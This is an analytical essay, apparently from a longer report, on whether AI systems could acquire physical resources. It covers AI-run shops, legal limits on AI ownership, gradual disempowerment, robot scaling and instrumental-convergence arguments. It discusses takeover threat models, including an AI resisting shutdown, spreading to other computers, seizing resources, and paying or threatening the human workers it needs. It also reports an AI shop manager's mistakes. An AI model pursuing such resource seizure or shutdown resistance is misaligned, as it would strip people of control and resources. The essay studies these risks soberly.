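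Other Andon Labs machines did worse. Wall Street Journal reporters talked one into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000, before costs, across seven machines. By June 2026, however, Lukas Petersson, a founder of the company, was telling Fortune (2026) that he did not think humans could do much better than the AI at Anthropic's office. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have had a human run the same machine for comparison.

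### Shops with a lease and staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells candles, books and snacks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna has hired three people.

Unlike Claudius, Luna can spend money without asking. Luna's post for Andon Market, *On Running a Real Business*, lists a bank account, purchasing, hiring and schedules among the things Luna controls. According to the post, no human approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand, and it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it faces a strategic question. Luna also claimed that if the shop fails, the failure will be its own. But Andon Labs owes three years' rent whatever Luna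 does, a total of $270,000, which is nearly three times Luna's budget.

After four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarizes a New York Times report. At that rate, the remaining $38,000 would last less than three months, although some of the early spending probably went toward setting up the shop. It was still losing money in September.

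Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It offered a worker an advance through a payment app on which it had no account, and posted an employee's salary where colleagues could read it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna did anything about it, because it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Luna eventually chose to dismiss this worker, perhaps the first time an AI boss had fired anyone. But Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us", and a human carried out the firing. Fortune adds that Andon Labs, not Luna, is formally the employer and guarantees the workers' pay.

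The company's café in Stockholm works much the same way. Andon Labs signed the lease, and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and made the job offers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. PYMNTS headlined its report *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) gives sales of just over $5,700 since mid-April, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left.

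Luna and Mona have moved physical goods and directed human workers, so AI systems do not seem to be confined to the digital world. But they are poor evidence that AI systems gain resources at people's expense, because the money has so far gone from Andon Labs to landlords, suppliers and employees, and any future profit would belong to Andon Labs.

### Why an AI cannot own the shop

Only a legal person can own property. Companies are legal persons, but no US state recognizes AI systems as legal persons. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its government bodies to do so, and Idaho passed a similar law in 2022. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a patent application could not name an AI as the inventor, because British patent law requires the inventor to be human.

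American law lets software make contracts on someone else's behalf. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs, so a supplier that Luna orders from can bill Andon Labs. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

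Banks have to verify who holds each account, so an AI cannot open one in its own name, but it can use its owner's card. Companies that want an AI to spend money therefore have it do so under their own legal identity. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that give the AI agent a substitute card number, which works only within limits the cardholder has set.

Cryptocurrency has fewer such barriers, because anyone or anything with a wallet's secret key can spend its contents. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. The chatbot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and fans of the currency sent the chatbot so many coins that its holdings were soon worth more than a million dollars. People called it the first AI millionaire, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the wallet.

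Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in 2014. A person would set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that the company does whatever a certain program decides, and then resign, leaving the company with no members. The program would then control the company and its property. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and under many states' default rules a company dissolves after 90 days without members. No court seems to have ruled on the idea.

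### Losing resources when no AI seeks them

The law determines who owns an AI company but leaves the company largely free to choose what to spend money on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose most of their influence, and with it their hold on resources, even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, sue and choose what to buy. They also serve people because they cannot run without them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who are willing to carry out orders.
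2. AI becomes able to do most of this work more cheaply. It does not have to do it perfectly. Anthropic made the same point about AI managers, which would only have to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases.
3. Competition makes AI hard to refuse. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that does not, and governments fear falling behind other countries.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to spend money on them. More of the economy's output goes into chips, power plants and machines, and less into food and housing.
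5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Rich AI companies lobby for favorable rules, AI-written media influence what voters want, and a government that lives on revenue from AI has less need of its citizens' cooperation.

Some people are already enthusiastic about the third step. Y Combinator's profile of Andon Labs gives the company's aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Petersson has talked to Fortune about AI-first firms undercutting established ones.

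Two imaginary companies show how the fourth step could happen without anyone wanting it. Each is worth $100 million and earns 10% a year. One pays 4% of its value each year to its shareholders, who spend it on food, houses and holidays, so the company grows by 6%. The other reinvests all its earnings in more data centers and grows by 10%. After 30 years, the first is worth $574 million and the second $1.74 billion. Because the second paid nothing to shareholders, it now owns three-quarters of their combined assets and can outbid the first for land.

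*Gradual Disempowerment* supports its argument with historical analogies, and nobody has yet measured such a shift. Its fourth step is the most doubtful, because people who no longer work may still vote, own the companies and tax them.

### Shareholders, voters and taxes

The second company's shareholders could demand a dividend at any time. People ultimately own almost all companies, directly or through pension funds and governments, so richer companies should mean richer people. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect that in a fully automated economy nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and worry mainly about who those owners would be. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Dividends would protect those households very well but do little for a tenant with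 no savings.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership may give people less control than it does now. If AI systems run a company in ways that its shareholders cannot follow, the shareholders depend on those same systems for advice on whether to pay a dividend. This weakens the shareholders' position, but absentee owners have long faced a version of the same problem, and most of them still receive income from what they own.

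Voters can protect people who own nothing. Retired people do hardly any paid work, yet they receive a large share of public spending in rich democracies, which suggests that a group can keep its claim on resources through votes alone. The comparison is imperfect because most workers expect to retire and have retired parents, so they have their own reasons to support this spending.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the opposite comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments that depend on oil revenue need little from their citizens, and many have neglected schools and suppressed opposition. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it keeps the proceeds in a public fund. Kuwait gives its citizens generous benefits but largely excludes the foreign workers who make up most of its population. So people whose labor is no longer needed do not always become poor. Much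 depends on which institutions exist before the money arrives and whom they count as citizens.

Governments would also have to find something other than work to tax. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue, and the corporate income tax about 11%. University of Virginia economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood found in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxes on consumption could replace taxes on labor as long as people do most of the consuming. If autonomous AI systems later absorb a growing share of resources, governments would have to tax those systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing stock, such as a forest, because taking more now leaves less to take later.

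In a follow-up essay, Kulveit called this sort of reassurance a shell game. When the discussion is about the economy, people assume that the government will redistribute the gains, and when it is about the government, they assume that voters or the culture will hold it accountable. He is right that these safeguards depend on one another. But they also back one another up, and if the change is gradual, people have time to pass a tax while they still have the votes. The argument is a good reason to settle the ownership and taxation of AI companies early, but it is much weaker as a prediction that people will fail to do so.

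### How to tell whether an AI has gained a resource

An AI has gained a resource for itself only if it still controls that resource after its owner, knowing what the AI controls, has tried to take it back using passwords, the bank, the courts and the power switch. A profitable AI-run shop would not show such a gain, because its owner could empty the account. If Andon Labs canceled Luna's card, Luna could no longer use it, so whatever remains of the $100,000 is Andon Labs' money.

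Investigators would also have to rule out a hidden person, such as a thief who has copied the key to a cryptocurrency wallet and is using the AI as cover. They would also need to see the AI keep using the resource, for example to rent the computers it runs on. If a program locks bitcoin in a wallet and loses the key, the owner loses the money without anyone else gaining it.

Truth Terminal's fortune fails this test as long as Ayrey can move the coins. An agent that takes computing power without permission passes it until somebody shuts the agent off, so duration matters. An hour on someone else's server is a much smaller gain than ten years' control of a power plant. A company like the one Bayern imagined could pass the test legally if a court upheld its right to its property against its founder.

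Checking whether each owner controls their own machines is not enough to detect gradual disempowerment, because people as a whole could lose ground even if every owner kept full control. Evidence of it would be a clear majority of shareholders or voters trying and failing to move electricity, land or money from machines back to people. Some towns have halted data centers, which shows that such attempts can still succeed, at least locally.

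## How much do AI systems depend on people, and could that dependence end?

Towns can still stop data centers partly because AI needs people to dig up the metals, make the chips, lay the cables, build the power stations and fix whatever breaks. Richards and colleagues inferred from this dependence that a superintelligence would preserve people, whom they considered as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people.

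They accepted that this could change. If machines took over mining, shipping, chipmaking, construction, cable-laying and all the logistics, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were a drain on its resources. But they thought such an economy was a long way off, because robots were improving much more slowly than software. They also expected each major step toward it to give people a chance to intervene.

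People's dependence on plants has not protected all plants. People cannot live without them, yet have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age, largely to make room for livestock and for crops such as wheat. Similarly, an AI that needed human labor would have a reason to keep enough workers alive, but not necessarily to keep everyone alive or comfortable.

### A two-species model

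A standard model from biology helps to separate needing someone from being good for them. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations for two species that affect each other's growth, and Georgii Gause used them in his work on Paramecium. A simple version for people and AI is:

growth of H = p × H × (K − H − aA)

growth of A = q × A × (L − A − bH)

H is the number of people and A is the amount of AI hardware in operation. K is the number of people the world could support without AI, and L is the amount of AI that could keep running without people. The constants p and q set the speed of change. Each unit of AI reduces the number of people the world can support if a is positive, and increases it if a is negative. The constant b gives the effect of people on AI, with the same sign convention.

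If AI cannot run without people, L is zero and b is negative, but a can be positive or negative. Suppose K is 100 and b is −0.5, so that each person supports half a unit of AI. Growth stops when both brackets equal zero, at A = 0.5H and H = 100 ÷ (1 + 0.5a). The last row of the table shows an AI that no longer needs people, with L at 60 and b at zero.

| AI's effect on people (a) | Does AI need people? | People | AI |
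|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (helps) | Yes | 125 | 63 |
| 0 | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| 0.4 (harms) | Yes | 83 | 42 |
| 2 (harms more) | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| 2 (harms more) | No | 0 | 60 |

AI depends completely on people in the first four rows, but the number of people ranges from 125 to 50. Richards and colleagues expected people and AI to have what biologists call mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. Dependence isn't enough to show this, because a tapeworm depends on its host and harms it. They also need a reason to think that AI's growth would help people.

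In this model, AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction. However large a is, some people remain, because AI shrinks when the human population does. In the last row, AI no longer depends on people, and an effect that had halved the population now eliminates it.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It treats *a* as fixed, although people can change it, for example by building a power plant before the data center that needs it. It tracks only the number of people, so it cannot show them becoming poorer. AI is also not a species, and a superintelligence that planned ahead might take care not to harm the people it needed. Richards and colleagues expected it to do so, but that is an assumption about the AI's behavior and doesn't follow from dependence alone.

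### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defined AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. By her definition, AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems, with the machines they controlled, could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every person suddenly died. They would have to keep the power on, repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make those into chips. Over a longer period, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and prepare for dangers such as solar storms.

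This definition covers what people have built as well as what AI can do. An AI capable of running a power plant would still depend on people if the plant had no robots. Cotra expects any delay from this to be short. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers would automate their own operations within a couple of years of having the technology, since this would be faster and cheaper.

In early 2026, Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has followed driverless cars for years, disagreed with her in a debate in Asterisk magazine (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

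| | Ajeya Cotra | Timothy B. Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More than 50% | Pretty unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No figure given | Less than 10% |
| Median estimate | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10% to 20% |

Lee's forecast is largely an intuition from watching other robots. Six years earlier, he saw Starship delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread, since they did not seem to need any major new technology.

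Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of the world's population. The full number may be much higher if she didn't count the people who provide those workers with food, housing and medical care. But if her guess is roughly right, AI's dependence on human labor gives it no reason to preserve most people.

The number of people AI systems need could fall a long way before it reached zero. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people with cameras and earpieces might be enough, if an AI told them what to do and millions of robots did the rest. Lee agreed that AI could direct human workers like this a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Even one job that robots can't do at a mine in Chile, for example, requires a person there.

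### Why copying software is not enough

Copying a model's file takes minutes and requires no new mines or robots, but it doesn't add computing power. An AI that copied itself a billion times onto spare disks could still think only as much as its processors allowed.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder, gives a rough idea of the limit. It considers a server with eight AI processors that performs about 30 million billion operations a second. By one estimate, a thirtieth of that is enough to match a human brain, so a million such servers could do the thinking of 30 million people at a time. They would use about 12 gigawatts of electricity. The brain estimate is very uncertain. If matching a brain takes 100 times as much computing, the same servers could do the thinking of only 300,000 people.

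AI can get more out of existing hardware. If engineers, or the AI itself, make a model twice as efficient, the same servers can run twice as many copies. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population to grow this way at first, by improving its code or training smaller models to do the same work. But she thinks these improvements would run out, and further growth would need more chips and power. An AI could also move onto servers used for something else, such as running a bank's website, but this would take computing power away from other users.

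AIs would need factories even if their number stopped growing, because hardware wears out. If servers last five years, keeping a million of them running takes 200,000 new ones a year.

### Robot hands

Lee thinks the bodies of today's humanoid robots, especially the hands, are not good enough. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls the robots. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

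The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, makes the strongest case on Lee's side. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Figure and Tesla have been training their robots on videos of people working, which do not record what those people feel. Brooks argues that AI learned to recognize speech and images only because engineers already had good ways to record and play back sound and pictures. They have no such methods for touch. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

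Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

The woman in the demonstration still lit the match. A person who took four times as long over every task but worked all 168 hours of the week would get as much done as a normal worker does in 42 hours. A slow robot that runs around the clock may therefore be good enough for packing boxes, but it would be useless for catching a falling part. The demonstration also understates how hard such tasks are for a robot, because the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles.

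Binder gives a similar reply in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that a robot doesn't need to grip a drill if an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm. Lee accepts part of this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

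In his essay, Brooks cited Benjie Holson's household tasks as a sign of how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence has since demonstrated most of them, which somewhat weakens his case. But the company trained its model on each task, and Brooks's main complaint was that robot hands do not generalize from one task to another. He also has a commercial interest in the question, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.

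### Repair

A robot that can do a job for an hour may still be uneconomical if it breaks down every week. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A human body can work for decades and heals minor injuries, such as a cut finger, by itself.

Whether AI systems could sustain themselves without people depends heavily on how much robot labor each repair takes. Suppose a robot works 168 hours between breakdowns. If a repair takes 8 hours of another robot's time, the fleet spends about 5% of its working hours on repairs. At 84 hours per repair, it spends half, and at 168 hours, the robots can do nothing but fix one another. Without people, the labor for each repair also includes the time robots spend making replacement parts such as motors, mining the copper for them, and repairing the manufacturing and mining equipment.

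Better design can lower this figure. Airlines and data centers often replace a whole faulty unit and repair it later, and a robot could do the same if the unit slid out easily. But power plants and factories last for decades, and most of those now in use have valves, cables and cabinets designed for people to reach. A self-sufficient AI would have to maintain this older equipment until replacing it.

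### Knowledge that nobody has written down

AI systems would also need to know how to do all this work. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart chip production. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from producing faults, and much of this may never have reached a textbook.

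Cotra answered that chip production is so profitable that companies will train AI on what these specialists know, and that future AI may learn new tasks quickly enough to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that workers were the constraint on production, although he agreed that building more chip factories would be profitable.

Interviewer Clara Collier pointed out that AI depends on thousands of other products, and that companies have less reason to automate the production of many of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make these products, just as one language model learned to write essays, hold conversations and produce code. This is plausible for common tasks, but a rare adjustment to one machine is harder to learn because there are few examples, and trial and error is expensive when each failed attempt ruins a batch of chips.

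### How much of the work needs a body

Binder's series goes further than either of them in measuring what machines would have to take over. It assumes AI that can do essentially any job a person could do remotely, and examines what work remains in an economy that produces only what it needs to make more of itself. Waiters, babysitters and lawyers disappear from such an economy, while construction, metalworking, machinery and electrical equipment grow. The series then divides the remaining jobs into tasks using O*NET, a US database of occupations, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

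| Kind of work | Share of labor |
|---|---|
| No longer needed, or possible to do remotely | About 53% |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% |
| Manual work outdoors | About 11% |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% |

The three kinds of manual work make up 33% of the total (the rows add up to slightly more because of rounding). Factory work should be the easiest of these to automate, because engineers can design the building around the robots. Binder also thinks machines can do most construction work, which is heavy but coarse, although he did not check each construction task. Repairs are harder because every breakdown is different. He guesses that if people tried to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of tasks, mainly work that people do by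 feel where they cannot see, and threading floppy things like cables.

AI systems would still depend on people even if machines could do all but a few percent of the work that keeps them running. If robots can maintain 97% of a power plant, the plant runs only until something in the other 3% fails. Jones and Tonetti, economists who have modeled automation, call the tasks machines can't do "weak links" because they limit the output of the whole economy, however good machines become at everything else.

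Binder's reply works only while there are still people. He argues that if people have to do one task in 20, everyone whose job has disappeared can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. The real limit would probably be lower, because the workers would have to be in the right places, as with Lee's mine in Chile.

But Binder's argument implies that AI's demand for land, metal and electricity could grow many times larger while AI still needs people. The fourth row of the two-species table, in which AI needs people but halves their number, may therefore matter sooner than the fifth.

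### How fast a machine economy could grow

Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, the speed of growth depends on how long the economy takes to copy itself. For an economy that makes a single product, the fastest possible growth rate is:

g = (1 − u − w) ÷ k

Here u is the share of output that production uses up, w is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. If u is 0.4, w is 0.1 and k is 0.8, then g is 0.625 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g, or about 13 months.

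Binder made the same kind of calculation for about 400 US industries, using government records of what each industry bought from the others in 2017. He added the cost of robots and computing in place of workers, and looked for the mix of industries that could grow fastest together. He assumed no new technology apart from the AI and robots.

The economy's growth rate is 0.788 a year, a doubling time of about ten and a half months, if factories run around the clock except for necessary downtime. Including the time it takes to build factories lowers the rate to between 0.63 and 0.68, a doubling time of 12 or 13 months, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*. Doubling would take about 20 months if half of all output went to people, and close to two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels. Robots add little to the cost, since a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around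 the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

These rates apply only after the economy has shifted toward heavy industry. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double from today's level, and two more years to double again. The world's data centers used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025. If a machine economy started with that much electricity and doubled its use every year, within six years it would need more than the whole world uses now. Power generation would grow more slowly than this at first, so the machine economy would have to get by with less electricity or outbid other users for it.

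Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that robots able to build more robots could double in number in about a year, whereas the last doubling in the number of robots took six years. Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically. But all of them assume the automation that Lee doubts. A forum user who shared Binder's interview with Fin Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, judged that Binder's analysis showed that rapid growth was possible but very little about how likely it was. Binder wrote that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

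Chips may be a more immediate problem. Readers of the first part suggested that advanced chip factories would delay everything because they are so complex and take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a machine economy needs, so it could build many factories at once, but he admitted he had not studied this in detail. Micron's first New York memory factory will not supply chips until 2030, which lends some support to the readers' objection, at least for the early years.

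Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, takes the skeptical side. It argues that AI cannot escape human control without machines, power and infrastructure of its own. This is correct, and Binder's calculations assume it too. The two differ on where the machines come from. In Binder's account, the AI does not have to seize anything because companies build the robots and factories for profit, and a country that forbids this misses out on the wealth that others gain.

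### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Lee thinks that replacing people would take between 100 million and a billion robots, and that reaching this number would take 10 to 20 years from the first good prototype. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, they would reach 100 million a year, slightly more than the world's output of cars, in a little over 13 years. This is a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings, and the time it takes is within Lee's range.

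The growth rates in the next table come mainly from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which measured production from 2022 to 2025. The 30% rate comes from *How quickly could robots scale up?*, where Todd notes that even many large companies have sustained it.

| Production grows like | Doubling time | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 6 months | 7 |
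| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 11 |
| The example above | 1 year | 13 |
| A large company growing 30% a year | 2.6 years | 35 |
| Industrial robot arms | 8 years | 109 |

The starting number of humanoids has little effect on the timeline. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16,000 in 2025, more than twice the International Federation of Robotics' sales figure, but starting from 16,000 instead of 10,000 shortens the timeline by only eight months. The doubling time has a much larger effect, and the six-month figure is the least reliable in the table. Production is easy to double when it is tiny, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity.

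Growth would also run into shortages of parts. A humanoid needs precise gears, called reducers, between its motors and joints. Denain and Rivière calculate that if every reducer the world now makes went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. In the example, production passes that level in the sixth year. They think reducer makers could expand to 10 to 30 times their present output by 2030 if demand surged, and that manufacturers could then plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year.

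Raw materials and factory space are less of a problem for building robots. Todd calculates that the world's car industry makes about 135 million metric tons of vehicles a year. At 80 kilograms each, 100 million robots would weigh 8 million metric tons, or 6% of that.

The number of robots at work would depend on how long they last as well as how many are made. If factories made 100 million a year and each robot lasted ten years, the fleet would eventually reach a billion. If each lasted only a week, like the robot with the worn-out elbow, no more than about 2 million would ever be working at once.

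### Whether people would notice in time

Richards and colleagues were probably right that a robot economy could not appear suddenly. Even at the fastest growth rate in the table, production would take seven years to rise from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million, and nobody could hide that many factories. But people would still have to recognize what was happening and be willing to stop it, even though each step would look like progress. For example, a mine without miners is safer and cheaper to run, so its owner would see no reason to treat it as a warning.

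It may also be hard to tell how far the process has gone. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help with some of it, and nobody knows whether AI could manage without people. She would like researchers to map everything AI depends on, count the people it could not do without, and track that number over time. Nobody seems to publish such a count. Lee would instead watch the number, price and durability of humanoid robots. He thinks specialized machines could do up to 99% of the work for a long time and still need a person for the rest, so he would take rapid progress in robotics without many humanoids as a sign that people were still essential.

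People might have much less warning if AI did not need robots like today's. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligence could direct people and laboratory robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks developing them might require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Nobody has built anything close to such machines, so there is little evidence on how long the work would take, even with a superintelligence.

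Waiting for full automation before acting would also be too late if an AI wanted power rather than independence from people. Cotra points out that AI systems could control the world while people still did essential physical work for them. If that work took a million people, the AI would need the cooperation of a large part of society, which people could refuse by striking. If it took a few hundred, the AI could pay or threaten them.

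## Would an AI system with goals of its own seek physical resources?

An AI that no longer needed people would have a reason to take resources from them only if it had a use for those resources. The best-known argument on the subject concludes that an AI with almost any goal would have such a use.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) introduced the argument with a chess-playing robot. He warned that, without very careful design, the robot would try to stop people from switching it off, spread to other computers and gather resources at other people's expense. In a later text, Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explained that the robot would seek resources even if nobody made it greedy. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would let it buy chess books and hire tutors.

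The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended the argument to almost any goal. Their combined case runs as follows.

1. An AI system has a goal and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. The goal could be almost anything, because intelligence does not commit an agent to any particular aim. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more matter and energy, which an agent can turn into computers, machines, backups and defenses.
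4. A capable agent notices this and acquires more whenever it expects the gain to exceed the cost.
5. Such an agent will therefore usually seek matter and energy as an instrumental goal.
6. People use the same matter and energy, so the agent may leave them with less.

Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no urge to file tax returns but do so because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other plans.

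The fourth step depends on how easily an agent can gather and use resources. Bostrom expected that an agent without an easy way to do this would often find it not worth the trouble. He also thought rivals of similar strength could affect whether it was worthwhile, in ways nobody fully understands. His strongest conclusions are about a superintelligence with no rivals.

### What an AI with digital goals would need

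Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on extinction from AI, argue on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, that an AI with purely digital goals could still seek physical resources. A believer in digital confinement could doubt this even after accepting all six steps for a robot. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy to humans, who evolved on the Earth's surface and have no built-in interest in what lies a hundred meters down, but dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal. Humans also make silage, a fermented grass they don't eat, to feed the cattle they raise for food.

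Even an AI that cared only about computation would need chips, power and cooling. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in pure mathematics. Bostrom considers an AI that needs only enough computing to run its mind and a virtual world, and sees no reason it would stop at that amount. More computers would let it think faster, last longer or simulate more lives, and it could use other machines to guard those computers.

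The mining analogy shows that indifference to a place does not keep anyone out of it, but it is little help in estimating how much an AI would take. People have left nearly all of the Earth's crust alone because digging up most rock costs more than the rock is worth. "Instrumental Convergence," from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. The comparison illustrates a shared instrumental goal well, but drivers stop filling up when the tank is full, so it does not show how much an AI would take either.

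### Goals that need only a little

Some AI goals might require as few resources as the driver's. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would only delay it. A deadline can have a similar effect, since an AI that has to finish by six o'clock gains nothing from a power plant that takes five years to build. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* says that an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible would not grow much either. The wiki treats such goals as rare exceptions, but a developer worried about resource acquisition could choose one.

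Bostrom replies that even a very limited goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. Suppose an AI has to make 32 paperclips. It makes them and is 99.9% sure that it counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specifications. A check that catches nine out of ten remaining mistakes would raise its confidence to 99.99%, and a second would raise it to 99.999%. The AI never reaches 100%, so if checking has no downside for it, it will keep acquiring equipment to check with.

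But the first check adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of success, and the second adds only 0.009. If the AI counts each check as a loss equal to 0.01 points, it runs the first one and stops. A tiny loss is therefore enough to end the checking, as long as it matters to the AI. A higher electricity bill for the family next door would not count as a loss unless the AI cared about the family or had to compensate them.

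An AI system may seek resources far away even if its goal concerns only one place. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but gathers resources from space to defend the planet and work out better ways of running it. Gathering them would take very little effort once the AI could build spacecraft that copied themselves.

Limited goals help only if developers can reliably give an AI the goal they intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. Gallow thinks it's fair to expect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some random thing, though he sets the point aside for the sake of argument.

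### When an AI would take everything

The paperclip example depends on whether the AI still values one more unit of a resource. The economist Joshua Gans built a model around the same condition in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In the model's "jungle" economy, agents take things from one another instead of trading, and each can seize everything that weaker agents own. One of the agents is an AI that wants only to make paperclips.

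In this model, the AI takes all the resources if it is stronger than every person and if the last unit of resources would still help it make more paperclips. The second condition is demanding. An AI with today's technology wouldn't meet it, because factories can't make paperclips out of water and the AI would have no use for most of the world's water. Gans points out that the AI could spend resources on research into how to use more materials. It would continue as long as each unit it spent made more than one additional unit usable.

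Gans then drops the assumption that the AI is strong from the start, and makes it pay for its strength. Suppose people own 100 units in total, divided evenly among them, and the AI becomes stronger than a fraction y of them at a cost of 40y² units. What it has left for paperclips is:

100y − 40y²

The table compares this with a case in which strength costs twice as much.

| Cost of strength | People the AI overpowers | Units taken | Units spent on strength | Units left for paperclips |
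|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40y² | All | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 80y² | 62.5% | 62.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 |

In the second case, the AI stops at 62.5% because overpowering each stronger person would use up more resources than that person owns. If it overpowered everyone, it would have only 20 units left. People in this model can therefore protect their resources by making them harder to seize, even if they cannot change the AI's goals.

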